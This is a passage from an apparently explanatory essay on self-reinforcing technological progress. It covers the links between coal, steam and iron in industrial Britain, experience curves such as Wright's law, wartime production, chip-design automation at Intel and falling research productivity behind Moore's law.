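Machine tools helped mechanics make more accurate machine tools. Coal, steam engines and iron formed a different kind of feedback loop, in which each mainly made the others cheaper and more plentiful. An engine that drained a coal mine provided fuel to run the next engine and to smelt the iron for it, but it did not improve that engine's design.

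### From the mine to the furnace

In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, installed a steam engine at a coal mine in Dudley. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. A beam turned this into an upward pull on a pump. World History Encyclopedia's *The Steam Engine in the British Industrial Revolution* says the engine raised 5,000 gallons of water an hour from a depth of 153 feet, which is about four horsepower.

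The engine wasted most of its fuel, because every stroke cooled the cylinder and the next had to heat it again. Allen (2010), in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective*, puts a 1727 engine's consumption at 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. At that rate the Dudley engine would have burned nearly two tons a day. This was practical at a coal mine, which could burn refuse coal that it could not sell.

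Ironmaking came to use both coal and steam engines, and it supplied parts for the engines in return. Ironmasters had smelted ore with charcoal, which required a great deal of woodland. In 1709 Abraham Darby of Coalbrookdale began to use coke, which is coal baked to drive off sulphur and other impurities. Coke furnaces needed a strong blast of air, usually from bellows driven by a water wheel. The wheel slowed in dry summers, so in the 1740s Darby's successors installed a Newcomen engine to pump water back up to it. By then Coalbrookdale was also casting engine cylinders in iron, which cost much less than brass.

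### Wilkinson's boring machine

James Watt patented an engine in 1769 that condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. Newcomen's builders had sealed the gap around a badly fitting piston with a layer of water, but water would have cooled Watt's cylinder. Watt therefore needed a cylinder that was very nearly round and straight, and for several years nobody could make one.

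Existing boring mills carried the cutter on the end of a long shaft. The shaft sagged, and the cutter tended to follow any bend in the rough casting. John Wilkinson, an ironmaster and cannon maker, patented a more accurate way of boring cannon in 1774, and by 1775 had built a different machine for cylinders. Since a cylinder is open at both ends, Wilkinson ran a stiff bar through it and supported the bar on both sides. The cutter moved along this bar, so it no longer followed bends in the casting. Watt's partner, Matthew Boulton, reported that a 50-inch cylinder was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling.

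In 1776 Boulton and Watt started their first two commercial engines. One drained a colliery near Tipton, and the other blew air into Wilkinson's blast furnace. In the following decade Watt's engines began to turn wheels as well as work pumps, and ironmasters used them to drive hammers and rolling mills. The boring machine was a single advance in accuracy that made a better engine possible, but most of the later exchanges between the three industries were of fuel, metal and power.

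### The Cornish engine reports

Watt's engine found its first large market in the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, which had to bring coal by sea from Wales. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, describes how Boulton and Watt charged each mine a third of what it saved on fuel compared with a Newcomen engine. They also refused to license the patent to local engineers who had improvements of their own. When the patent expired in 1800, the mine owners no longer had to pay, and they let their engines deteriorate.

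In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly publication, later known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which listed the design, operation and performance of each engine. Its measure of performance was "duty", the number of pounds of water that an engine raised by one foot for each bushel (84 pounds) of coal. Engineers could see which engines performed best and copy them.

Nuvolari gives several reasons why they shared this information. Investors usually held shares in several mines, so they gained when the whole district's engines improved. Mines hired engineers for one engine at a time, and a good published result helped an engineer win the next job. No theory could predict how a new design would perform, so comparing many engines was the best available guide. The engineers also largely stopped patenting. *Data for engineering design* finds that Cornwall's share of British steam patents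 fell from 9.4% before 1813 to 0.9% in the forty years that followed.

The reports appeared just as Richard Trevithick introduced an engine that used high-pressure steam expansively. Its steam valve closed partway through the stroke, and the trapped steam kept pushing as it expanded. An engineer quoted by Nuvolari wrote in 1844 that small changes since 1821 had raised the average engine's duty from 28 million to over 50 million, and the best engines' duty from 47 million to over 100 million. The effect of the reports is hard to separate from that of high-pressure steam, but engineers elsewhere could also have used high pressure and for decades mostly did not.

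The gains slowed after about 1846. Bessen and Nuvolari, in *Diffusing new technology without dissipating rents*, explain that most improvements came with new engines, and that the number of good mining sites, skilled engineers and capable foundries limited how many the district could install. Cornwall produced about two thirds of the world's copper in the 1820s and 3% in the 1870s, after miners elsewhere had found cheaper deposits. Average duty fell as mining declined.

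### Fuel efficiency and its ceiling

Estimates of fuel use vary with the engine and the test, but the trend is clear. The last column below assumes that a pound of coal holds 14,000 British thermal units (BTU) of heat. One horsepower-hour equals 2,545 BTU.

| Engine | Coal per horsepower-hour | Share of heat turned into work |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen, 1727 | 44 lb | 0.4% |
| Newcomen, improved by John Smeaton, 1772 | 17.6 lb | 1% |
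| Watt, 1770s | 8.8 lb | 2% |
| Cornish, 1847 | 3 lb | 6% |
| Very high pressure, early 1900s | 2 lb | 9% |

The first and fourth figures are Allen's. The second and third come from Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018), and the last from Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003). *What if they gave an Industrial Revolution and nobody came*, a summary of Allen's work, reports that the most efficient engines of the late 1800s burned less than one pound, though ordinary engines burned much more.

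The gains from each engine design levelled off, and further progress needed a new design. Smeaton improved the proportions of Newcomen's engine but could not stop it from wasting heat by cooling its own cylinder. Watt removed that waste but kept to low-pressure steam, and Cornish engineers then made further gains by using high pressure.

Steam engines also faced a physical limit in addition to these practical ones, which the French engineer Sadi Carnot identified in 1824. A heat engine can turn at most 1 − (T₂ / T₁) of its heat into work, where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the steam and the condenser, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or 16%.

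Higher pressure raises this limit because it raises the temperature at which water boils, but each further increase adds less. Crafts reports that the highest pressure in textile mills rose from 60 to 200 pounds per square inch between 1850 and 1900. This raised the steam temperature from about 153°C to 198°C and the limit from 27% to 34%, so more than tripling the pressure raised the limit by only a quarter. Real engines stayed well below the limit because they also lost heat up the chimney and through the cylinder walls.

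Few engineers knew of Carnot's result before about 1850, and some believed in incorrect limits. In 1838 G. H. Palmer calculated from the accepted theory of heat that no engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, though the best Cornish engines had already done so. He concluded that the Cornish figures must be exaggerated.

### Testing the loop

The three industries grew greatly. The horsepower figures below come from Crafts, and those for coal and pig iron (crude iron from a blast furnace) are rounded historical estimates for Britain.

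| | 1800 | 1830 | 1870 | About 1910 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam horsepower | 35,000 | 160,000 | 2,060,000 | 9,659,000 |
| Coal, million tons a year | 15 | 30 | 110 | 287 |
| Pig iron, million tons a year | 0.2 | 0.7 | 6 | 10 |

Railways account for some of the growth after 1830. They burned coal, carried it cheaply to places far from a mine or port, and bought iron. Crafts counts about 7,000 miles of line by the early 1850s. If each mile had a single track with rails weighing 75 pounds a yard, the rails alone took more than 800,000 tons of iron, more than Britain produced in 1830.

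Steam power grew by about 5% a year from 1800 to 1830, 6.6% from 1830 to 1870, and 4.3% from 1870 to 1907. Coal and iron also grew more slowly after 1870 than in the forty years before. The growth rate rose for a few decades and then fell, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration should have kept it rising.

One reason is that the savings the industries passed to one another were limited. Suppose coal makes up half the cost of engine power, and engine power makes up a fifth of the cost of coal. If a better design makes power 10% cheaper, coal becomes 2% cheaper. That lowers the cost of power by another 1%, which lowers the cost of coal by another 0.2%, and so on. Power ends up about 11% cheaper, so the loop adds only about a ninth to the original gain. Each round of savings is a tenth of the previous one because the two shares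 multiply to 0.1. Wages and other costs keep each share below 1, so the savings always shrink from one round to the next.

The loop could still have accelerated if cheaper power and a larger market had led to ever faster invention. As a rough test, the table of fuel use shows that the work obtained from a pound of coal rose by about 2.1% a year between 1727 and 1772, and by about 2.4% a year between 1772 and 1847. Inventive effort seems to have grown far more. Nuvolari's figures show about one steam patent a year from 1698 to 1812 and 25 a year from 1813 to 1852. Patents are a poor measure of effort, especially in Cornwall, but they rose more than twentyfold while fuel efficiency improved at a nearly constant rate, which suggests a loop strength well below 1.

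The effect on the whole economy was also modest. Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, gives these growth rates for British output per head:

| Period | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| 1700 to 1750s | 0.19% |
| 1750s to 1800s | 0.44% |
| 1800s to 1850s | 0.74% |
| 1850s to 1870 | 0.58% |
| 1870 to 1913 | 0.8% |
| 1950 to 1973 | 2.4% |

Total output grew by 2.08% a year in the first half of the nineteenth century, but population growth accounted for 1.34 points of that. Population growth added miners, ironworkers and customers, but the loop between coal, steam and iron did not directly produce it.

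Crafts estimates how much steam, including railways, contributed to growth in output per worker by adding the effect of giving each worker more steam equipment to the savings from cheaper steam power. For example, the yearly cost of a horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 between 1870 and 1910, at constant prices. Across all the engines in use, this saved £38 million a year, or 1.8% of national output, but over forty years it added only 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. Together, the two effects added 0.01 percentage points a year before 1800, 0.02 from 1800 to 1830, and 0.38 at their peak between 1850 and 1870. According to Allen's 2009 book of the same title as the lecture, that peak was two fifths of all growth in output per worker.

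Steam had its greatest effect about eighty years after Watt's engine. Water power remained cheap, and steam did not catch up with it until 1830. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power. MacLeod and Nuvolari (2009), in *'Glorious Times'*, point out that the first mechanized factories ran on muscle and water, so much of early industrialization did not depend on steam.

### What came from outside

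Historians disagree about which outside inputs mattered most, and Allen emphasizes prices. British wages were among the highest in the world and coal near the mines was very cheap, so a machine that replaced labour with fuel could be profitable in Britain but not elsewhere. Allen traces these prices to overseas trade, which enlarged London and raised wages. The growing city used up nearby firewood, and by 1580 charcoal cost twice as much as coal for the same heat. In this account, the loop needed a coalfield, a trade boom and mines to drain. Once engines used little fuel, they became profitable in other countries too, and Britain lost its advantage.

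*Energy and the English Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley, 2010) argues that coal itself was the essential input. Earlier economies got nearly all their heat and power from plants, as firewood, animal feed or human food. These uses competed for land, so growth in one eventually restricted the others. Coal removed this limit because it held energy from plants that grew millions of years ago. By 1850, replacing Britain's coal with firewood would have required more woodland than the whole area of England and Wales. Better engines could not have overcome such a shortage, because they also needed fuel.

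Mokyr (2008), in *The Contribution of Economic History to the study of Innovation*, objects that western Europe already used a good deal of coal and peat before the Industrial Revolution. Mokyr thinks the important change was in useful knowledge, as people began to study nature and production systematically and to make the results easier to obtain. Skilled craftsmen could improve a technique for a while, but without new knowledge from outside their trade the improvements would eventually stop.

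Cornwall offers some support for all three. Expensive coal gave its engineers a reason to save fuel, as Allen would expect, and the published reports gave them the access to knowledge that Mokyr describes. The engineers' trial and error worked for 35 years and then brought diminishing returns. Crafts says that efforts to raise steam pressure increased after 1850, when the theory of heat explained why higher pressure helped. Wrigley's argument concerns how large the industries could become, and is compatible with either of the others. Broadberry combines Allen's and Mokyr's arguments, describing inventors who responded to prices in a society shaped by the Enlightenment.

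### Jevons on the limits of coal

The economist William Stanley Jevons described both the loop and its limit in *The Coal Question* (1865). He argued that more efficient engines would increase the use of coal, contrary to what many people expected, because cheaper power would attract so many new customers. Scottish ironmasters cut the coal needed for a ton of iron by more than two thirds between 1830 and 1863, but their total use of coal rose tenfold. Cheap iron also helped other industries that burned coal.

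British coal use was then growing by about 3.5% a year. Jevons calculated that at this rate it would rise from 84 million tons in 1861 to 2,600 million in 1961, and that the total used by 1970 would exceed all the coal thought to lie within 4,000 feet of the surface. He expected growth to slow long before the coal was gone, because miners would have to dig deeper and coal would become more expensive.

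Growth slowed, and output peaked in 1913 at 287 million tons. At Jevons's rate, it would have been about 500 million that year. Geology was only part of the reason. Demand also weakened, oil later replaced coal in many uses, and the mines had stopped becoming more productive. Engines pumped out the water and hauled up the coal, but miners still cut more than nine tenths of it by hand. Output per miner fell from about 300 tons a year in the 1880s to about 260 in 1913, so the industry could expand only by hiring more people.

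## Costs that fall as more is produced

The cost of many manufactured goods falls as factories make more of them. Lower prices usually increase sales, which leads to more production and lowers the cost again. Coal, by contrast, did not become steadily cheaper as people dug more of it. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) found no long-term trend in its inflation-adjusted American price over 150 years.

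### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published figures on the cost of building aeroplanes. The cost fell by about the same percentage each time the total number built doubled. Economists call this Wright's law and write it as:

C = a × X^(−b)

C is the cost of a unit, and X is the number of units made so far, which economists call cumulative production or experience. The constant a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how fast the cost falls. Each doubling of X multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. Wright's figures gave a learning rate of about 20%, so 2^(−b) is about 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

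If the first plane costs $100,000, the second costs $80,000, the fourth $64,000 and the 1,024th about $10,700. The tenth doubling cuts the cost per plane by 20%, as the first did, but it takes 512 more planes instead of one. A factory that builds 100 planes a year doubles its total by the end of its second year, again by the end of its fourth and again by the end of its eighth. So if annual output stays constant, costs fall more and more slowly.

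Wright's claim was narrower than many later uses of the formula. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that Wright studied the manufacture of a fixed design and left out new designs. Thompson's *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (2012) says that Wright also took care not to call the result a learning curve, and that he proposed three explanations for it.

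### Arrow's theory of learning by doing

Geanakoplos explains in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics* that growth models of the 1950s treated technical progress as something that arrived with time. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought this amounted to admitting ignorance and gave governments nothing to act on. In 1962 he proposed that people learn by solving the problems that come up in production, so progress depends on how much they have already produced. One of his examples was the Horndal ironworks in Sweden. It made no new investment for 15 years, but its output per hour of work rose by nearly 2% a year, or about a third in all.

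Arrow measured experience by total investment to date. In his model, each new machine needs slightly less labour than the one before, following a formula like Wright's, and keeps the same design until its owner scraps it. Because other firms can use what a machine's makers learned, a firm that invests does not receive the whole benefit, and firms together invest too little.

In the long run, output per worker in this model grows at b / (1 − b) times the growth rate of the workforce. If b is 0.32 and the workforce grows by 1% a year, output per worker grows by 0.47% a year. If the workforce stops growing, output per worker eventually stops growing too. Jones later reached a similar conclusion about researchers.

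### When sales can sustain an acceleration

For a single product, the strength of the loop depends on how buyers respond to a lower price. The elasticity of demand, η (eta), is the percentage rise in annual sales that follows a 1% fall in price. If the price falls in step with the cost, annual sales are D × C^(−η), where D reflects the size of the market. Annual sales are also the rate at which experience grows, so putting Wright's law in place of C gives:

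dX/dt = D × (a × X^(−b))^(−η) = constant × X^(b × η)

This equation has the same form as the Jones equation, with experience in place of ideas and b × η in place of φ. Acceleration sustains itself only if b × η, the loop strength, is above 1. With b at 0.32, η has to be above 1 / 0.32, or about 3.1.

For experience to keep growing at the same percentage rate, annual sales must double each time experience doubles. In the worked case, each doubling of experience cuts the price by 20%, so a 20% price cut must double annual sales. If η is 2, each 20% cut takes 28% longer than the one before, while if η is 4, each takes 18% less time.

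A loop below the threshold can still be valuable because it multiplies progress that comes from outside. Suppose better materials from other industries lower the cost by 1% a year, and population growth enlarges the market by 2% a year. If buyers ignored the price, the cost would fall by 1 + (0.32 × 2), or about 1.6% a year. With η at 2, lower prices increase sales, and the added experience lowers the cost further. This multiplies the yearly fall by 1 / (1 − 0.64), or about 2.8, bringing it to about 4.6%. The loop between coal and steam multiplied savings in the same way, but it added only about a ninth.

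### How long buyers can respond so strongly

At an elasticity of 3.1, cutting the product's price by 20% roughly doubles the amount people buy, so they spend about 60% more on it. If the product started as a thousandth of all spending in an economy of constant size, fifteen such cuts would lower its price by about 96% and raise spending on it above the economy's total spending.

The real price of solar panels has fallen further than that. Terzi and Nicoli (2026), in *From Sputnik to Starship*, put it at $130 per watt in 1975 and $0.31 in 2023, both in 2023 dollars, a drop of 99.8%. They report a learning rate of 20.2% between 1975 and 2019, almost the same as in the worked case. A product that began with a noticeable share of spending could not keep an elasticity above 3.1 throughout such a fall. Once people spend a fixed amount on the product, η is 1, so b would have to exceed 1, which requires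 a learning rate above 50%.

Demand can respond much more strongly to price cuts for a while, especially when a product is about to undercut a rival. The first practical use of solar cells was to power the satellite Vanguard I in 1958. Farmer and Lafond give a price of $256 per watt in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, which was too expensive for almost any use on Earth. Later price cuts opened the much larger market for ordinary electricity. But after a product has taken most of its rival's customers, further cuts can add sales only from new uses and replacements. Solar panels last for decades, so annual sales could fall once everyone who wants them has them.

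Demand for space launches grew unevenly as costs fell. Terzi and Nicoli found that launch costs have fallen since the early 1990s, but the payload sent to orbit annually grew by an average of only 4% a year between 2000 and 2019. Since 2020 it has grown by 31% a year. Perhaps launches had to become cheap enough before some large uses made sense. But price was not the only influence. Costs began to fall faster around 2010, when SpaceX introduced the Falcon 9 rocket with support from a NASA programme.

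### Testing the law on many technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with five other formulas on 62 technologies, from chemicals to computer hardware. For each technology and every possible starting year, they fitted each formula to the earlier data and forecast the later costs.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and a general version of Moore's law was nearly as accurate. Moore's law originally described the regular doubling of transistors on a computer chip. The general version assumes that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. A formula based only on annual production did just slightly worse over short periods, so some of the saving may come from making goods on a larger scale.

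A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. The two laws' forecasts were usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount.

Farmer and Lafond's own test began with 66 technologies, of which 53 had a statistically significant fall in cost. The rates varied widely:

| Technology | Average yearly change in cost |
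|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% |
| Transistors | −39% |
| Solar panels | −10% |
| Cars (US) | −8% |
| Milk (US) | −2% |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% |

Assuming a constant average rate of improvement, with random shocks that accumulate over time, gave reasonably good forecasts for most of the improving technologies. A loop above the threshold should make the rate rise from decade to decade. But many of the data series cover only 15 or 20 years, so a slow acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

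### Time or experience

If Wright's law describes why costs fall, a government can lower the cost of a product by buying more of it, but if costs fall with time alone, as in the general version of Moore's law, buying more makes no difference. The two laws forecast costs almost equally well, so comparing their accuracy does little to show which one describes the cause.

The reason is that production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows by 15% a year and cost falls by 5% a year, a graph of cost against cumulative production, with both on logarithmic scales, will be a straight line with b equal to about 5 / 15, whatever caused the fall. The economist Devendra Sahal had noticed this possibility decades earlier. Nagy and colleagues confirmed it by predicting each technology's b from its two growth rates, and the predictions closely matched the measured values.

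Falling costs may even cause production to grow, rather than the reverse. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned economists about relying on such curves. Suppose that producers learn nothing from making a product, and that outside inventions lower its cost by 5% a year. If the price elasticity of demand, η, is 2, the lower price raises sales by 10% a year. If population and income add another 5%, sales grow by 15% a year. The graph would then show a learning rate of 21% and fit Wright's law almost perfectly, although production had done nothing to lower the cost.

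The same mistake can make a weak loop look stronger than it is. Someone who attributes the whole fall in cost to experience will estimate b as 5 / 15. If they also attribute all the growth in sales to the lower price, they will estimate η as 15 / 5. The product of these estimates is 1, as it would be for any technology whose cost and production both change exponentially. An ordinary exponential trend will therefore look like a loop exactly at the threshold unless the observer allows for outside causes.

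Adding time to the equation as a second explanation seldom solves the problem. When production grows exponentially, the logarithm of experience rises almost linearly with time, so statistical methods cannot separate their effects. Nagy and colleagues tried a formula by Nordhaus that included both. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from their comparison.

### The Liberty ships

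Economists looked for cases where they could see more of what happened inside the factory. During the Second World War, American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of largely standard design, and the labour needed for each ship fell sharply. A well-known 1965 analysis credited the fall to what workers and managers had learned.

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001) used records in the US National Archives to add new data on the yards' investment in buildings and equipment. The estimated rate of learning was sensitive to these data. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, read Thompson's results as showing that labour productivity rose mostly because of the extra equipment. Thompson also found that the yards had achieved part of the increase by letting quality fall. The yards did save labour, but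 that saving doesn't account for the cost of the equipment or the lower quality of the ships.

Thompson's second study of the yards was more favorable to the idea of learning. Earlier researchers had reported that shipyards quickly lost what they had learned, in which case a yard would have to keep building just to stay as productive. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) found a much lower rate of forgetting, possibly zero.

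New designs can also account for much of an experience curve. Terzi and Nicoli examined 4,405 rocket launches between 1960 and 2025, a period in which the average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit fell from $87,023 to $3,868 in 2024 dollars. The learning rate was 21.2% for launches as a whole but only about 6% within a family of related rockets. Before 1995, costs within families rose, and the average fell only because payload shifted to cheaper families. Since then, costs within families have also fallen, but the shift has contributed more to the decline. Repeated production of the same rocket explains only a small part of the saving. At a learning rate of 6%, b is 0.09, and η would have to exceed 11 for the loop to accelerate.

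### War production as a natural experiment

Lafond and colleagues used data on the rest of America's war production to separate the effect of experience on costs from the effect of time. Generals ordered weapons because they needed them at the front, so low prices had little effect on total demand. Production also rose steeply and then fell, which made the two effects easier to tell apart. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached a peak of 400 a month that September. Output had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the hours of labour per car kept falling.

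The researchers collected three datasets and estimated how much of the fall in cost was associated with experience and how much with a time trend common to all the products. The last two columns below follow from their estimates of b.

| Data | Share of the fall due to the time trend | Learning rate | Elasticity needed for acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles | 33% | 14% | 4.6 |
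| Unit costs of 523 military products | 60% | 4% | 18 |
| Contract prices for categories of equipment | 54% | 7% | 9.4 |

Without accounting for time, the first set gave a learning rate of 20%, the same as Wright's. Accounting for time and comparing month-to-month changes lowered the estimate to 14%.

This is better evidence that production itself lowers costs than a peacetime curve is, though the size of the effect is uncertain. The contract prices are the weakest of the three sets. When the researchers gave each category its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the margin of error was wide. Products also differed greatly. An earlier study of Boeing's B-17 bomber, which Lafond and colleagues discuss, found that productivity stopped rising when the factory cut production.

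In these estimates, the effect of experience also includes the effects of anything else that grew with production, such as research and new machinery. The researchers had no monthly research figures for each product, so they could not say how much of the saving came from practice on the factory floor. They also could not observe whether lower costs led to more production, because the government was buying for the war. Ford's armoured car took less and less labour to build, but its production never returned to the peak of September 1943.

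## Computers that design computer chips, and what Moore's law cost

Computer chips help engineers design better chips, because the engineers work on computers. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip would keep growing exponentially. This was the origin of Moore's law, and the number has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s.

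In his 1965 paper, Moore doubted whether engineers could design such complicated products fast enough, according to *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016), a history by people who built the company's design tools. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had 2,300 transistors, and the Pentium of 1993 had 3.1 million. A draftsman placing one transistor a minute would have needed about a week for the 4004 and 26 years for the Pentium.

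### How programs took over the drawing

Factories print circuits onto silicon by shining light through patterned masks. The Computer History Museum's *Designing Integrated Circuits* shows how workers prepared a mask for an early memory chip. They copied the design onto a sheet of film called Rubylith, cut and peeled away parts of the film by hand, and shrank the pattern photographically onto a glass plate. During the 1970s Intel's draftsmen began storing and checking their layouts on computers, but engineers still designed most circuits with pencil and paper.

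Engineers also began using computers to predict how a circuit would behave. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote SPICE, a program that calculates how the voltages in a circuit change over time. Intel's version could handle a few hundred transistors, far fewer than a processor has. For larger designs, Intel's engineers wrote programs that described only what the circuits should do at each step. In 1978 they wrote one for a mathematics chip by working backwards from drawings of its transistors. For their next main processor, the 80286, they wrote the program first and then translated it into circuits by hand.

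This approach owed much to a 1979 textbook by Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology and Lynn Conway of Xerox. The Computer History Museum's *Semiconductor History* credits the book with demystifying chip design for designers of whole systems. Its design rules gave the smallest safe widths and gaps for the lines on a chip, so a designer did not need to know every detail of the factory. Intel also adopted the book's idea of letting signals change only on the beats of a clock. One group of engineers could then check the logic while another checked that the signals settled before the next beat.

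Intel first used automatic placement on the 386 processor, released in 1985. A Berkeley program called TimberWolf arranged small standard circuits using simulated annealing. The program makes random changes to a layout and keeps those that improve it. It also keeps some changes that make the layout worse, but fewer as it goes on, which helps it avoid settling too early on a mediocre layout. This method takes many attempts, and Intel had plenty of time on an IBM mainframe to run them.

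The 486 had four times as many transistors as the 386 and reused much less of the previous design. Intel doubted it could afford, find, train and manage enough extra engineers. Instead, a team of about 100 used logic synthesis, in which a program converts a description of what a circuit should do into a network of standard circuits. Other programs then placed and connected them. Intel used this system only for the control logic. Engineers still laid out by hand the data path, which carries and processes the numbers, to make it small and fast.

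Intel then began using its own chips to design new ones. Its designers wanted to develop the 486 on computers that used the 386, and the Pentium on computers that used the 486. A system called NetBatch pooled Intel's workstations around the world, so a team could run its simulations on machines whose users had gone home for the night.

### What the computers could not do

Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity* explains that by the 1980s chips had too many parts for people to place and connect them all by hand. The number of parts kept doubling over the next two decades. At one transistor a minute, a draftsman working full time would need 58,000 years to draw a chip with seven billion. It was also impossible to check a whole processor's logic without simulating it.

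But engineers still had to decide what a chip should do, write the description, and work out how to test it. People also had to invent the programs. Much of the added computing power went into checking more complicated chips. Gelsinger and colleagues report that the simulations used for this checking still take more than 80% of the computing resources, and that the checking work grows faster than the chip does. Even so, a rare division error in the Pentium got past the checks and caused a business crisis.

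People could also be slow to make full use of their tools. Intel's layout staff had a new editor for drawing the Pentium's data path, but they used it much like the old one. Basic training and some extra automation tripled their productivity within weeks.

Design software also cannot make a transistor smaller. As transistors shrank, chipmakers needed light with a shorter wavelength to print them. ASML, a Dutch equipment maker, developed machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and according to Fortune (2024), no one can make today's leading chips without them. Chip design was a feedback loop that also drew on several outside inputs, including university research, new physics and a lot of money.

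### Counting the research behind Moore's law

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

An earlier version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), explains the calculation. It starts with the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip equipment from 1971 to 2014. Firms such as IBM also did other research, so the economists estimated how much of their spending to count from the share of their patents that concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. For example, if firms spent $1 billion when the average income was $50,000, the research effort would be 20,000 people, even if some of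 the money went on equipment.

They defined research productivity as the growth rate of the technology divided by this effort. They assumed chip density grew at a constant 35% a year, the continuous rate that doubles a quantity every two years. Since effort rose 18-fold and growth stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18. It fell by an average of 6.8% a year, enough to halve it every ten years.

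The size of the fall depends on which spending counts. The last column below shows the return to research, which is 35% divided by the growth in effort.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Growth in effort a year | Return to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's spending, scaled by its share of chip patents | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
| Main estimate | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Broad count, with less weight on conglomerates and memory makers | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
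| Intel alone | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

We can infer little about the industry from Intel's figure, because the company did only 0.4% of the research in 1971 and a far larger share later.

Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity almost everywhere else they looked. It fell by about 5% a year for crop seeds and for the American economy as a whole. It also fell in more than 85% of the companies they studied. One of their two measures for cotton rose instead, by 1.3% a year. Nintil, a blog about research on progress, mentions a follow-up study that extended the finding beyond the United States.

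### Objections to the measure

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short response to the working paper, questions its benchmark, which treats a constant percentage improvement as a constant output of ideas. But 35% of a billion transistors is far more than 35% of 2,300. Density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the number of transistors added each year rose by about the same factor. Research effort rose 18-fold, so the number added per researcher grew more than 150,000-fold. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. However, percentages are the right measure for judging a feedback loop, since they determine whether growth speeds up or slows down.

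Other objections concern the count of researchers. Allowing for duplicated work, by setting λ at 0.75 instead of 1, reduces the yearly fall in productivity from 6.8% to 5.1%. Leaving out some firms active in the 1970s would make the rise in effort look too large, so the economists took care to include companies that later faded, such as Fairchild. Leaving out contributions from other fields, such as materials science, would instead hide part of the fall in productivity. Some research also had other aims, such as saving energy, and firms may have done some research mainly to protect their market position.

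Dividing spending by wages leaves out improvements in computers. A laboratory that spent the same share of its budget on computers in 2014 as in 1971 got vastly more computation for its money. Any help from faster computers therefore appears as higher research productivity instead of greater effort, and productivity fell despite that help.

### Two readings of the same figures

A return to research of about 5 is very high. It means that each doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of transistor density, a 32-fold improvement. Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply a return of only about 0.3 for the whole American economy, though that figure is based on productivity instead of transistor counts, so the two are not strictly comparable. Someone who expects AI to speed up technology could reasonably cite chips as a field where extra research effort brought large improvements.

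The same return also shows that the loop was too weak to sustain the pace by itself. In the Jones equation, the return is λ / (1 − φ), so if λ is 1, a return of 5 means that φ is 0.8, below the critical value of 1. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have grown by a factor of (1 + 0.07t)⁵ after t years. By 2014 it would have risen about a thousandfold instead of three-million-fold, and its growth rate would have fallen from 35% to about 9% a year, which means doubling every eight years.

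Better chips could have made up the difference by adding to research effort. At a return of 5.1, acceleration would sustain itself if a 1% rise in density added more than 0.19% to effort. Effort grew by 6.8% a year and density by 35%, so effort rose by 0.19% for each 1% rise in density. But this match is automatic, because the return was calculated from the same two growth rates. Learning curves can mislead in the same way.

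Counting the whole 0.19% as part of the loop assumes that better chips caused all the growth in research effort. They caused some of it, because they sold well and the sales paid for research. Bloom and colleagues suggest that the many uses of information technology made it worthwhile to keep spending more on research as its productivity fell. But the world economy and the supply of educated workers were also growing, and any growth in effort that came from outside the loop puts it below the threshold. Even if better chips caused all the growth, a three-million-fold increase in chip density brought only an 18-fold increase in research effort.

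### Naam's argument about Intel

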